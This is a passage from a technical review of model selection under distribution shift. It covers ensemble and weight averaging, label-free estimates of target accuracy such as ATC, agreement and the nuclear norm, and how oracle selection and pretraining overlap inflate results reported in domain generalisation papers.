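| Two images from the same digit group (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Pairs with the same label favour colour because colour predicts the label better than shape does. Pairs from the same digit group favour shape, but a user who chooses them has already decided that the digit matters and the colour does not. Pairs are a practical way to apply such knowledge when the user can name the irrelevant change.

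In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) learn the score's weights instead of setting them by hand. They link similar source examples of the same class into a graph and compute several measures of its shape. They then train the weights on these measures so that the score barely changes when they rotate the features or add slight noise, and gets worse when they shuffle the labels. They report choosing models close to the best available in their main tests. But a network that recognises only colour also produces orderly groups that shuffled labels would break up, so this training signal does not distinguish stable features from spurious ones.

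### Averaging predictions

Averaging offers a guarantee that no selection score can. Let $\bar{f}$ be the average prediction of $M$ models. For any example with label $y$,

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i - \bar{f})^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the squared error of the averaged prediction, called an ensemble, is at most the average squared error of its members. This holds for every example, and therefore in every domain, including a target without labels. The same is true of cross-entropy. On average, an ensemble is therefore at least as good as a member picked at random, and it gains most when the members disagree. The best member may still be better, and the guarantee does not extend to the error rate.

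An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to use. Weight averaging reduces this cost by averaging the networks' parameters $\theta_i$ to make a single network. As *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) explains, the result approximates the ensemble when the networks come from similar training paths:

$$f\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \theta_i\right) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_i f(\theta_i)$$

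Averaging the parameters of two networks can fail when the parameters are far apart, even if both networks compute the same function. For example, suppose a tiny network with parameters $(a, b)$ computes $abx$ from an input $x$. The parameters $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give the output $x$, but their average, $(0, 0)$, always gives 0. The nearby parameters $(1.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1.1)$ both give $0.99x$, and their average, $(1, 1)$, gives $x$.

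Three methods apply averaging to domain generalisation:

- **SWAD**, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the weights at many closely spaced steps of one training run, over an interval chosen to avoid overfitting. The user no longer has to pick a single checkpoint, but still needs a rule for where the interval starts and ends.
- **Ensemble of Averages**, from Arpit and colleagues in 2022, keeps a moving average of the weights in each of several independent runs, then averages the resulting models' predictions. The user has to choose when the moving average starts and how many runs to pay for.
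- **DiWA**, from Ramé and colleagues in 2022, averages the weights of independently trained models. The runs have to stay close enough for their weights to be compatible, and the user decides which ones to include.

All three also require the user to choose the ordinary training settings. Some averaging methods add models one at a time according to how well they perform, so they still need a way to score candidates without target labels.

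*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) says weight averaging is effective for domain generalisation, and attributes DiWA's benefit to lower variance when the input distribution shifts. This fits Zaveri's finding that random seeds alone can change which setting looks better. *DGSAM* (2025), a training method that seeks solutions whose loss is flat in each source domain, treats SWAD as the state of the art. It reports higher accuracy than SWAD in several cases and suggests combining the two methods.

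Comparing two new methods does not show how much either would gain on datasets used to develop neither. A stricter test would fix the averaging interval and the number of runs on some datasets, then use other datasets to compare the averaged model with the model chosen by pooled validation. Without such a test, the case for averaging is still stronger than the case for the selection scores, because the inequality above does not depend on a benchmark. But the inequality compares the ensemble with its average member, not with the model chosen by pooled validation.

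### Shortcuts that survive averaging

Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but not those they share. If every candidate relies on colour, so does their average.

Even a mixed pool may not help. Suppose a colour model outputs a probability of 85% for red images and 15% for green ones, and a shape model outputs 75% for the digits 5 to 9 and 25% for the others. For a red digit from 0 to 4, the average is 55%, so the ensemble makes the same prediction as the colour model. This happens whenever the two models conflict, so the ensemble's accuracy on the reversed target is 10%, the same as the colour model's. Its squared error there is 0.36, below the members' average of 0.42 but well above the shape model's 0.19.

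The ensemble follows shape only if fewer than about 42% of its members are colour models. A user who averages over many penalty weights therefore still makes a choice by setting how many weak and strong penalties to include. Averaging several runs with the same penalty weight is safer, because those runs differ mainly by chance, but the user must still choose the weight in some other way.

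## Using unlabelled target data to rank or reject models

Unlabelled target inputs, such as unread films at a new hospital, may help in choosing a model, including its penalty weight. Several methods use them to estimate a model's accuracy or to rank candidates, and these methods work well on many shifts. On Colored MNIST, however, most of them select the colour classifier.

### Estimating accuracy and ranking candidates

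A user deciding whether to use a model needs an estimate of its target accuracy, but a user choosing among 45 candidates only needs their order. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points ranks the models perfectly but is no help in deciding whether to use one. A method that estimates 70% and 71% for models whose true accuracies are 71% and 70% is off by only one point on each but ranks them in the wrong order. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore test label-free scores separately on the two tasks.

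Ranking is easier in one respect, because two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their predictions differ. The gap in accuracy is therefore at most the rate at which they disagree. If two candidates disagree on 3% of the target inputs, choosing the worse one lowers accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, whatever the labels are. In the Colored MNIST target, the colour and shape classifiers disagree on 70% of the images, so the choice could change accuracy by up to 70 points.

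### What the inputs leave open

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on all such methods in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose the user knows the exact distributions of the labelled source data and the target inputs. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable only if the user's assumptions leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels in the target. If two relations remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and the user cannot determine from the data which one holds.

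Garg and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, among others, as showing that it is impossible to learn the best target predictor from labelled source data and unlabelled target data without further assumptions. Garg and colleagues' own result is about the related problem of evaluating an existing predictor. It covers arbitrary classifiers, so the data may still narrow the range of possible accuracies for a particular model.

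Either of two common assumptions is enough to identify a model's accuracy on the target data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of labels given the input stays the same, and every kind of target input also occurs in the source. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The two assumptions can imply different accuracies for the same data.

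Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and a certain sign appears on the films of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. A classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever the sign appears is right for 85% of source patients. At the target hospital, the sign appears on 27% of films.

- Under covariate shift, 82% of the patients with the sign have pneumonia and 89% of those without it do not, as in the source. The classifier's accuracy is 87%.
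- Under label shift, the pneumonia rate must be 10%, since 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27. The classifier's accuracy is 81%.

The unlabelled films give no reason to prefer one figure over the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions and conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift.

### Weighting the source examples

Importance-weighted validation assumes covariate shift. It reuses the labelled source examples, but counts each one according to how common its input is in the target:

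$$R^{T}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac{p_T(X)}{p_S(X)}\, \ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. The user can estimate the ratio $p_T/p_S$ by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The user then multiplies each candidate's validation losses by this ratio and chooses the candidate with the lowest weighted average.

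Suppose that 80% of source patients and 30% of target patients are young. Model A is right for 90% of young patients and 60% of old ones, and model B is right for 80% of each. In pooled validation, A scores 84% and B scores 80%. Weighting young patients by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and old ones by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 changes the scores to 69% for A and 80% for B, so B ranks first.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because it depends mostly on a few old patients. With these weights, 1,000 validation patients give about as precise an estimate as 390 unweighted ones. If the source contained no old patients, weighting could not make up for their absence.

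On Colored MNIST, the method increases the lead of the worse classifier. Colour matches the digit group in 67.5% of the pooled source images and 30% of the target images, so matching images get a weight of 0.44 and conflicting ones 2.15. On the conflicting source images, the colour classifier is right 65% of the time and the shape classifier 35%. Weighted accuracy over all source images is 74% for the colour classifier and 53% for the shape classifier. Weighting therefore increases the colour classifier's lead from 10 points to 21, although the shape classifier is 65 points more accurate in the target. The method fails because the weights correct only for the change in the mix of inputs, while the probability of a label given the colour and the digit also changes.

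Measurement noise can also break the covariate shift assumption. In *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows*, Ito, Tanji and colleagues (2026) classify quantum states whose labels depend on an ideal state, but the experimenter observes a distorted version of it. The same observed state can therefore come from different ideal states in the source and the target, and so have different labels. Reliable target labels may be infeasible to compute in this field.

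### When the source labels are selective as well

Hospitals usually know an outcome only for the patients whom a doctor decided to test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate target risk when the mix of patients shifts and the source labels are incomplete in this way. Their formula adds a second weight:

$$R^{T}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[r(X)\, \frac{D}{q(X)}\, \ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

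Here $r(X)$ is the density ratio from the previous formula, $D$ is 1 if the patient has a label and 0 otherwise, and $q(X)$ is the probability that a source patient with inputs $X$ has one. Suppose that, in the example above, doctors tested 10% of young source patients and 50% of old ones. Model A's estimated error in the target then depends on the correction:

| Correction | Estimated error of model A |
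|---|---|
| None, labelled patients only | 27% |
| For the missing labels only | 16% |
| For the shift between the two populations only | 38% |
| For both | 31%, the true value |

The formula requires covariate shift, sufficient overlap between the two populations, and a nonzero chance of a label for every kind of patient. The decision to test must also depend only on recorded variables. If doctors order a test because a patient looks unwell, and nobody records that impression, the correction fails. The data cannot confirm that this condition or covariate shift holds.

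The user has to estimate both weights, and dividing by a small probability can make the result unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore use the labelled source patients to predict each target patient's loss, average these predictions, and correct the average with the weighted prediction errors on the labelled patients. The remaining bias depends on products of estimation errors, so it is small when all the estimates are reasonably good.

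They tested this on American intensive care records, with one source hospital and three target hospitals whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. With real patient characteristics and simulated outcomes, their estimator had the least bias at all three targets, but at two of them a method that made only one of the corrections had about the same typical error. With real laboratory results, the methods often gave different estimates, and nobody could check which was right because results were missing. When the researchers simulated a change in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, every estimator became more biased as the change grew.

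### A threshold on confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own prediction. Average confidence is the simplest label-free estimate of accuracy, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead:

1. On labelled source validation data, measure the model's error rate.
2. Find the threshold $t$ such that the share of source examples with confidence below $t$ equals that error rate.
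3. Estimate the target error as the share of target examples with confidence below $t$.

If a model is wrong on 20% of source images and its confidence is below 0.65 on 20% of them too, ATC sets the threshold at 0.65. If the model's confidence is below that threshold on 45% of target images, ATC estimates that its target accuracy is 55%.

The method requires the counts to match, but not the individual examples. Garg and colleagues prove that it works in a simple model with a spurious feature, and a numerical version shows why. In this version, the sign of a stable feature always equals the label, 1 or −1, and the feature's size is uniform between 1 and 5. The spurious feature is 1 or −1. The classifier adds the stable feature to three times the spurious one and predicts the sign of the sum. Its confidence grows with the sum's distance from zero.

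When the spurious feature points the wrong way, the classifier is wrong if the stable feature's size is below 3, which happens half the time. The sum of the two features lies within 1 of zero if that size is between 2 and 4, which also happens half the time. When the spurious feature points the right way, the classifier is correct and the sum is at least 4 from zero. The share of examples within 1 of zero therefore equals the error rate, however often the spurious feature points the wrong way. If it does so for 10% of source examples and 90% of target examples, both the error rate and this estimate of it rise from 5% to 45%.

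This result depends on the stable feature keeping the same distribution in the target. If the stable feature's size there is uniform between 1 and 3, the classifier is wrong whenever the spurious feature points to the wrong label, so its error is 90%. Only half of these misclassified examples fall below the threshold, so the estimated error stays at 45%.

Colored MNIST violates the theorem's assumptions in another way, because shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time. The theorem also rules out classifiers that ignore the stable feature, as the colour classifier does. That classifier is 85% confident on every image, red or green, and half the images are red in every domain. Its average confidence is therefore 85% in both the source and the target, while its true target accuracy is 10%. ATC needs some variation in confidence to place its threshold, but if that variation comes from small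 differences unrelated to the label, its estimate is also 85%.

If a network uses both features, its average confidence falls on the target data, but by much less than its accuracy. Suppose it outputs the correct probabilities for the pooled source data, so that its confidence is 94% when colour and digit match and 65% when they conflict. They conflict more often in the target data, so its average confidence falls from 85% to 74%, and ATC's estimate of its accuracy falls to about 68%. But the network still predicts the label that colour indicates whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy is also 10%.

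On ordinary shifts, ATC is much more accurate than in these examples. For a network trained on ImageNet and tested on newly collected versions of it, ATC's estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The errors were larger when the target contained subgroups absent from training, such as new breeds within a class. On four such datasets, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, although ATC still did better than the alternatives.

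### Agreement between models

Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, can be measured on target data without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that when source and target accuracy fall on a line across neural networks, source and target agreement do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy did not follow a line, neither did agreement. This pattern held across more than 20 benchmarks, but it is an observation rather than a theorem, and the two lines matched only for neural networks.

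It suggests a check and two estimates, all on the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy:

- **The check.** Plot target agreement against source agreement for pairs of candidates. If the points lie close to a line, choose the candidate with the highest source accuracy.
- **ALine-S.** Fit the line to the agreements and use it to convert each model's source accuracy into a target accuracy.
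- **ALine-D.** For each pair of models, use their agreement in the two domains and their source accuracies to estimate their average target accuracy. With at least three models, solve these equations together for the individual accuracies.

For satellite images from later years, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A network with 70% source accuracy has a probit value of 0.524, which the line maps to 0.379, or a predicted target accuracy of 65%. The line fitted to the true accuracies would predict 63%.

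ALine-S cannot improve on a ranking by source accuracy, because a line with a positive slope keeps the candidates in the same order. It therefore selects the same model as pooled validation, though it adds an estimate of target accuracy and a check on the linear fit. ALine-D can change the order because it uses each model's agreement with the others on the target data.

The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

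| Target | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17, a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Agreement did not follow a line on the last two datasets, so the user would have had a warning, but it is less clear what they should do next. ALine-D beat ATC on both datasets, but plain average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on iWildCam, with an error of 4.5 points.

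The method can work with checkpoints from a single training run if the user has few models. In two such tests, the average errors were 2.2 and 3.6 points, somewhat larger than with independently trained networks.

### What agreement shows on Colored MNIST

Let $s$ and $c$ be the accuracies of the shape and colour classifiers. If their errors are independent given the label, as in Colored MNIST, the two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

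$$a = sc + (1 - s)(1 - c)$$

The two classifiers agree on 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of the pooled source data, but on only 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of the target data. Agreement therefore falls by more than half, although confidence gave no sign of the shift in either classifier.

The fall does not show which classifier has failed. An agreement of 30% fits the true accuracies, 75% for shape and 10% for colour, but also fits 21% for shape and 85% for colour. Rearranging the formula gives

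$$(2s - 1)(2c - 1) = 2a - 1 = -0.4$$

so one classifier must be right at most 30% of the time and the other at least 70%. The user knows that one of the two is good and the other is worse than guessing, but has no way to tell them apart from the images alone.

Part of this conclusion survives without independence. Two classifiers can both be right only where they agree, so for any number of classes

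$$s + c \le 1 + a$$

With 30% agreement, the two models' target accuracies add up to at most 130%. Their source accuracies add up to 160%, so the sum has fallen by at least 30 points. This inequality holds for any shift, and it does not conflict with the impossibility result because it limits only the sum.

The line test can miss this problem. Suppose the pool contains several colour networks and several shape networks, and two networks of the same kind agree on 95% of images in both domains. On the plot, same-kind pairs form a cluster at 95% source agreement and 95% target agreement, and mixed pairs form one at 67.5% and 30%. A line fits two clusters perfectly, so the pool passes the test. ALine-S and ALine-D both estimate a target accuracy of 70% for colour and 45% for shape, which is again the wrong order. In a pool of colour networks alone, agreement would be the same in both domains,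 and each network's estimated target accuracy would be its source accuracy.

### Confidence and the spread of predictions

A model can be confident and still assign almost everything to a few classes, which often happens under a strong shift. Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with what they call dispersity, the spread of predictions across classes. Their best-performing score uses the prediction matrix $P$, with one row of class probabilities for each of $n$ target inputs and one column for each of $k$ classes:

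$$\text{score} = \frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n, k)\, n}}$$

$\|P\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two classes and 100 inputs, a model that assigns 50 inputs to each class, all with probability 1, scores 1. If it assigns all 100 to one class with probability 1, it scores 0.71. If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every input, it scores 0.5.

Deng and colleagues compared 12 label-free scores on large pools of models, including 180 standard ImageNet networks. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true target accuracy. The WILDS column averages results over three datasets, including Camelyon17.

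| Score | ImageNet shifts | CIFAR-10 shifts | WILDS | Camelyon17 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| ATC | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Spread of predictions only (class entropy) | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The Camelyon17 result is the most useful, because source accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. ATC, which sets its threshold on source data, ranks the models barely better than chance, while the nuclear norm recovers much of their order by target accuracy.

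These correlations do not measure how much accuracy the user would lose compared with oracle selection. As with Zaveri's rank correlations, the top-scoring model may be several accuracy points below the best. The 12 scores also do not include source accuracy, so the comparison does not show whether the nuclear norm would beat pooled validation on the shifts where source accuracy works.

Unequal class frequencies weaken every score that rewards an even spread of predictions. This matters in medicine, where a correct model should assign most patients to the healthy class. In tests with one ImageNet model, the combined scores became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Average confidence was less affected.

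On Colored MNIST, the colour classifier gives label 1 a probability of 85% on half the images and 15% on the other half. Its nuclear norm score is exactly 0.85 in every domain, and the shape classifier's is 0.75. The distribution of the colour classifier's outputs doesn't change in the target, so any score based only on those outputs must also stay the same.

### Consensus and activation statistics

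The candidates' combined prediction can also stand in for the missing labels. EnsV, a selection rule for domain adaptation, averages the predictions of all candidates on the target inputs and picks the candidate closest to that average. This works well when most candidates are good and make different errors, because a collapsed model's predictions will be far from the average. But when most candidates make the same errors, the average is wrong too. If 30 of 45 candidates rely on colour, for example, EnsV picks a model with 10% accuracy.

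Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Coherence*, use the activations inside the network, mainly to choose a checkpoint from one training run. For each checkpoint, they compute the average and a few related statistics of every layer's activations, once on source validation data and once on a few target inputs. They then look for the moment when the two sets of statistics stop moving together:

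$$t^* = \arg\max_{t}\, \left[C(0, t) - C(t, T)\right]$$

$T$ is the end of the run. $C$ is the correlation between a source statistic and the matching target statistic over part of the run, multiplied by the fraction of the run that part covers. If the correlation is 0.9 over the first 60 of 100 epochs and −0.8 over the last 40, stopping at epoch 60 scores 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86. In large networks, the method takes a weighted average of the layers' stopping times, with more weight on layers that show a clearer divergence.

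The procedure assumes that target accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls, and that this peak does not come after the source peak. With five unlabelled target images and a large network trained on ImageNet, the results were:

| Target | Source validation | Neural Coherence | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.8% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 34.1% | 34.3% | 35.3% |
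| Food-101 | 41.7% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| iNaturalist | 19.5% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

On four other targets, source validation already chose the best checkpoint, and the new method lost at most 0.34 points. Over all eight targets, the new method reduced average regret from 0.99 points to 0.48. This average depends on the mix of targets, since the researchers deliberately included both kinds. For Food-101 and iNaturalist, they had to train a new final classifier for the new classes, so only the choice of checkpoint was label-free.

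On ImageNet-Sketch, choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on five labelled images gave 31.0%, much worse than using the activations from five unlabelled images. Accuracy did worse because five images can barely distinguish the checkpoints by that measure, while activations provide many more measurements per image.

The same idea could apply to penalty weights, since they also form an ordered sequence, but Guiroy and colleagues tested it only on checkpoints and on the choice of training data. A reversed correlation between colour and label would be hard to detect this way, because a feature that responds only to colour has the same average and variance in every domain. Only statistics that combine that feature with shape could change.

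### Matching the method to the shift

The user's belief about the shift should decide the method, since the unlabelled data cannot.

| Expected change in the target | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, all of which also occur in the source | Importance-weighted validation | The label given the input changes too |
| The same, with source labels for only some examples | The estimator of Ulichney and Coston | Unrecorded reasons for labelling |
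| Class frequencies | Weights for each class, estimated from the target inputs | The classes themselves look different |
| Image quality, or a new sample collected in a similar way | The agreement check, then source accuracy to choose and ATC or ALine-D to estimate | New subgroups, or errors that all candidates share |
| A strong change in appearance with roughly balanced classes | Nuclear norm | Unequal class frequencies |
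| Target accuracy peaks early in a training run | Neural Coherence | A target peak after the source peak |
| The relation between a feature and the label | None of these without further knowledge | A confident choice of the wrong model |

Someone choosing between a weak and a strong invariance penalty is usually in the last row. Target inputs can still help if the user knows which feature is stable. On Colored MNIST, a user who is sure that shape keeps its 75% accuracy can work out from the 30% agreement between shape and colour predictions that colour's accuracy has fallen to 10%. The user chooses the model based on what they know about shape, and uses the unlabelled images to calculate how much accuracy colour has lost.

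### When to reject every candidate

Unlabelled data are better at showing that something is wrong than at choosing a replacement. Four findings are good reasons not to use any of the candidates yet:

- **Agreement has fallen too far.** If two models' source accuracies add up to clearly more than one plus their target agreement, at least one has become less accurate. Without outside knowledge of which one, the user should not trust either.
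- **The target contains inputs unlike any in the source.** The signs are a classifier that separates the two domains almost perfectly, or a handful of source examples that carry most of the importance weight. The harmless explanation is a visible difference that has nothing to do with the label, such as a hospital's metal token, so the user should look at the films.
- **The predictions have collapsed.** If every candidate assigns nearly all target inputs to one class, and the user has no reason to expect that class to dominate, the outputs probably carry little information.
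- **Every estimate is below what the task requires.** Such estimates can be too low, like the 53% that importance weighting gives the shape classifier, but the user then has no evidence that any candidate is good enough.

A pool that passes all four checks may still be unsafe. If all the candidates rely on colour, they will agree with each other in the target and be as confident as before, even if colour no longer predicts the label. The pool should therefore include at least one model built to rely on different features, such as a network trained on grey images, which would then disagree with the others.

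Disagreement also shows where a few labels would be most useful. In the Colored MNIST target, the shape classifier is right on 96% of the images where it and the colour classifier disagree. An expert who labelled ten of those images would agree with the shape classifier on nine or ten of them.

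## Reporting the choice and judging someone else's

Chen and colleagues report that CMA, their method for matching gradients and curvature across domains, beats ERM by 2.3 points on average over five DomainBed datasets. They chose the settings for both methods using labelled images from the target domain. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with pooled validation, and the lead is 0.2 points.

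| Selection rule | ERM, five datasets | CMA, five datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | CMA, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | 69.2% | 71.5% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Pooled validation | 68.1% | 68.3% | 51.7% | 51.4% |

A reader who saw only the first row would probably think that CMA helps on an unlabelled target. To judge such a result, the reader needs to know which decisions used information about the target. Chen and colleagues disclose this, but target information can also influence decisions in ways that are harder to spot.

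### Oracle selection as the headline result

About two-thirds of CMA's lead in the first row comes from Colored MNIST. On the target that reverses colour, CMA has 44.3% accuracy with oracle selection and 10.0% with pooled validation. (Even 44.3% is worse than guessing.)

Oracle selection can make a method look better even if its settings are no better on average. Suppose two methods have the same average target accuracy across their settings, but the standard deviation is 1 point for one and 5 points for the other. A researcher who tries five settings of each, as Chen and colleagues did, and keeps the best on the target gains about 1.2 points for the first method and 5.8 for the second. Invariance penalties can change a model a lot, so they probably benefit more than ERM. Oracle selection raised CMA's average by 3.2 points and ERM's by 1.1.

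Chen and colleagues defend using target data to choose a model. They argue that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data, and that nobody should expect a model chosen on source data to do well on a different distribution. This is true of many deployments. But a user with target labels has an easier problem and could also train on those labels, so a comparison meant for that user should include this option. It should also include the number of labels used to choose the model.

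The number of labelled images used to choose settings can be large. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets aside 20% of each domain for this purpose, which is about 500 images for an average PACS domain and almost 20,000 for an average DomainNet domain.

POGM, the method Do and colleagues propose, looks for training steps that suit all the source domains while staying close to ERM's step. The main table uses oracle selection and gives averages over seven datasets of 71.7% for POGM and 68.7% for ERM. Other tables vary one setting at a time and report results under both oracle selection and pooled validation. POGM's average in these tables is at most 70.7% with oracle selection and 66.9% with pooled validation. ERM averaged 66.6% with pooled validation in the 2021 version of DomainBed, so POGM's lead shrinks from 3 points under oracle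 selection to about 0.3 under pooled validation. The comparison is rough because Do and colleagues list a smaller network for three of the datasets than DomainBed used.

The paper's appendix also contradicts itself, stating in one passage that the researchers kept the models with the best source validation accuracy and in the next that they kept those that did best on target data.

When a paper does not name its selection rule, its results on Colored MNIST can suggest which one it used. Chen and colleagues compared nine methods on DomainBed's version of the dataset. The methods' average accuracies over the three targets ranged from 51.4% to 52.2% with pooled validation and from 53.5% to 66.1% with oracle selection. An average far above 52% therefore suggests oracle selection, although a method with outside knowledge about colour could also reach it.

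### Settings fixed before the search begins

Han Yu and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that a team could narrow its search ranges after seeing target results and then apply pooled validation within them. The team's paper would describe the selection rule correctly, but readers could not tell that target results had influenced the search.

POGM shows how much one such decision can matter. Its search radius $\kappa$ limits how far the training step may move from ERM's. Do and colleagues compared three values by target accuracy:

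| $\kappa$ | Average target accuracy, other settings chosen by pooled validation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.6% |
| 0.1 | 65.3% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |

Their main experiments use a radius of 0.5 on the same seven datasets. They don't say whether they chose it before or after this comparison. If they chose it after, the choice raised their results by as much as 2.1 points, a gain they might not have got by choosing the radius with pooled validation.

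Changing the range can also be legitimate. Yu and colleagues lowered the range of penalty weights for one method, MMD, because its training loss would not fall otherwise. They state both ranges and the reason for the change, which depends only on source data.

Yu and colleagues also suggest limiting leaks of this kind by requiring one trained model to serve several targets. They measured the leak as the accuracy gained by choosing settings on the target instead of by pooled validation. For three of the targets in NICO++, a collection of photographs taken in different surroundings, the leak was 1.26 points when each target could have its own setting and 0.72 when all three had to share one. Across four groups of targets in NICO++ and DomainNet, sharing reduced the leak by 35% to 79%, but most of the leak remained in three of the four groups.

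### Subgroup labels in the validation data

Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on benchmarks for spurious correlations, such as Waterbirds. Each group is a combination of class and attribute, for example waterbirds on land backgrounds. They often also select models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which for Waterbirds requires a background label for every validation image.

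A selection rule that uses group labels has information about which correlation will break. Yu and colleagues argue that using such a rule should count as oracle selection, at least for methods presented as not needing group labels. They cite a study by Idrissi and colleagues in which selecting by average validation accuracy performed significantly worse than selecting by worst-group accuracy.

The loss can be large. In one small example, a validation set has two equally common classes of bird, and 95% of the images have the usual background for the species.

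| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, usual background | 99% | 95% |
| Accuracy, unusual background | 60% | 85% |
| Average validation accuracy | 97.1% | 94.5% |

Choosing by average accuracy selects model A and loses 25 points of worst-group accuracy. With 1,000 validation images, only 25 of each species would have the unusual background, so even a user with group labels would estimate model A's 60% worst-group accuracy with a standard error of about 10 points.

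*Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of methods for such shifts, reports results separately for three situations. If researchers know the attributes in both the training and validation data, it selects models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best each method could do. If they know the attributes only in the validation data, it uses worst-group validation accuracy. If they don't know them in either, it uses worst-class accuracy, because the classes are the only groups left.

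Worst-class accuracy doesn't help in the bird example, because model A is more accurate in both classes. Worst-class accuracy would select model B only if more than about 14% of the images in one class had the unusual background. The mix of backgrounds in the validation set affects the choice even without group labels. If the set's builders mixed the backgrounds evenly, as they might in a test set, average accuracy would select model B, and the even mix would be information about the target.

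Chen and colleagues selected models by worst-group validation accuracy when they trained linear classifiers on fixed features. CMA's worst-group accuracy was 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than ERM's on three datasets. The chosen gradient penalty ranged from 10 to 5,000 and the curvature penalty from 1 to 1,000, so no single default would have matched the labelled search. The paper describes a search over 49 combinations of penalties for CMA but no search for ERM, so some of the gain may come from the extra search.

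A large model can sometimes supply missing group labels. In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) used four datasets to test five training methods that need these labels. The best worst-group accuracy was 62.5% with the true labels and 61.3% with labels that vision-language models had guessed. When half the labels had random errors, the methods lost between 3.6 and 18.6 points. The labels were used for training, but a user could label a validation set the same way.

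### Pretraining data that already contain the target

Most image experiments start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. If the target domain also consists of photographs, pretraining has already exposed the network to that style.

Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same pretrained ResNet-50 in two ways. Linear probing trains only the final classifier and leaves the pretrained features unchanged, while fine-tuning trains the whole network on the source domains. If the network were learning what it needs for the target from the source domains, fine-tuning should do better than linear probing.

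| Target | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average of four targets | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| VLCS, average of four targets | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| TerraIncognita, average of four targets | 37.6% | 48.1% |

Fine-tuning on the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS added nothing to the pretrained features when the target was photographs, but fine-tuning on the other three domains added 31 points when the target was sketches. Yu and colleagues also measured each domain's distance from ImageNet, using a standard metric for comparing image collections. In PACS, photographs were closest and sketches furthest, and fine-tuning helped more as the distance grew.

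Linear probing might also outperform fine-tuning because fine-tuning can damage good features. But this explanation requires the pretrained features to have already suited the target, so the high accuracy would still not be evidence of learning from the source domains.

Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch, or pretraining without category labels. With one label-free method, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on Office-Home and linear probing scored 43.4%. Label-free pretraining reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it, because the network may still have seen many photographs.

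Yu and colleagues then compared ten training methods again with label-free pretraining. Fishr fell from third place to eighth, and RSC, a method that hides the strongest features during training, rose from seventh to second. The rankings exaggerate the change, because with the larger of the two new networks, the methods from second to ninth place were within 0.8 points of each other. The paper also reports that the new rankings agree better with those from training from scratch, with rank correlations of about 0.6 instead of 0.26. With only ten methods, however, even 0.6 is not clearly different from zero.

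SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, came first in every ranking, all of which used pooled validation. It also beat ERM by 1.2 to 4.5 points in the three comparisons with pretrained networks on NICO++. NICO++ appeared after SWAD, so these comparisons come close to the independent test that other selection and averaging methods lack.

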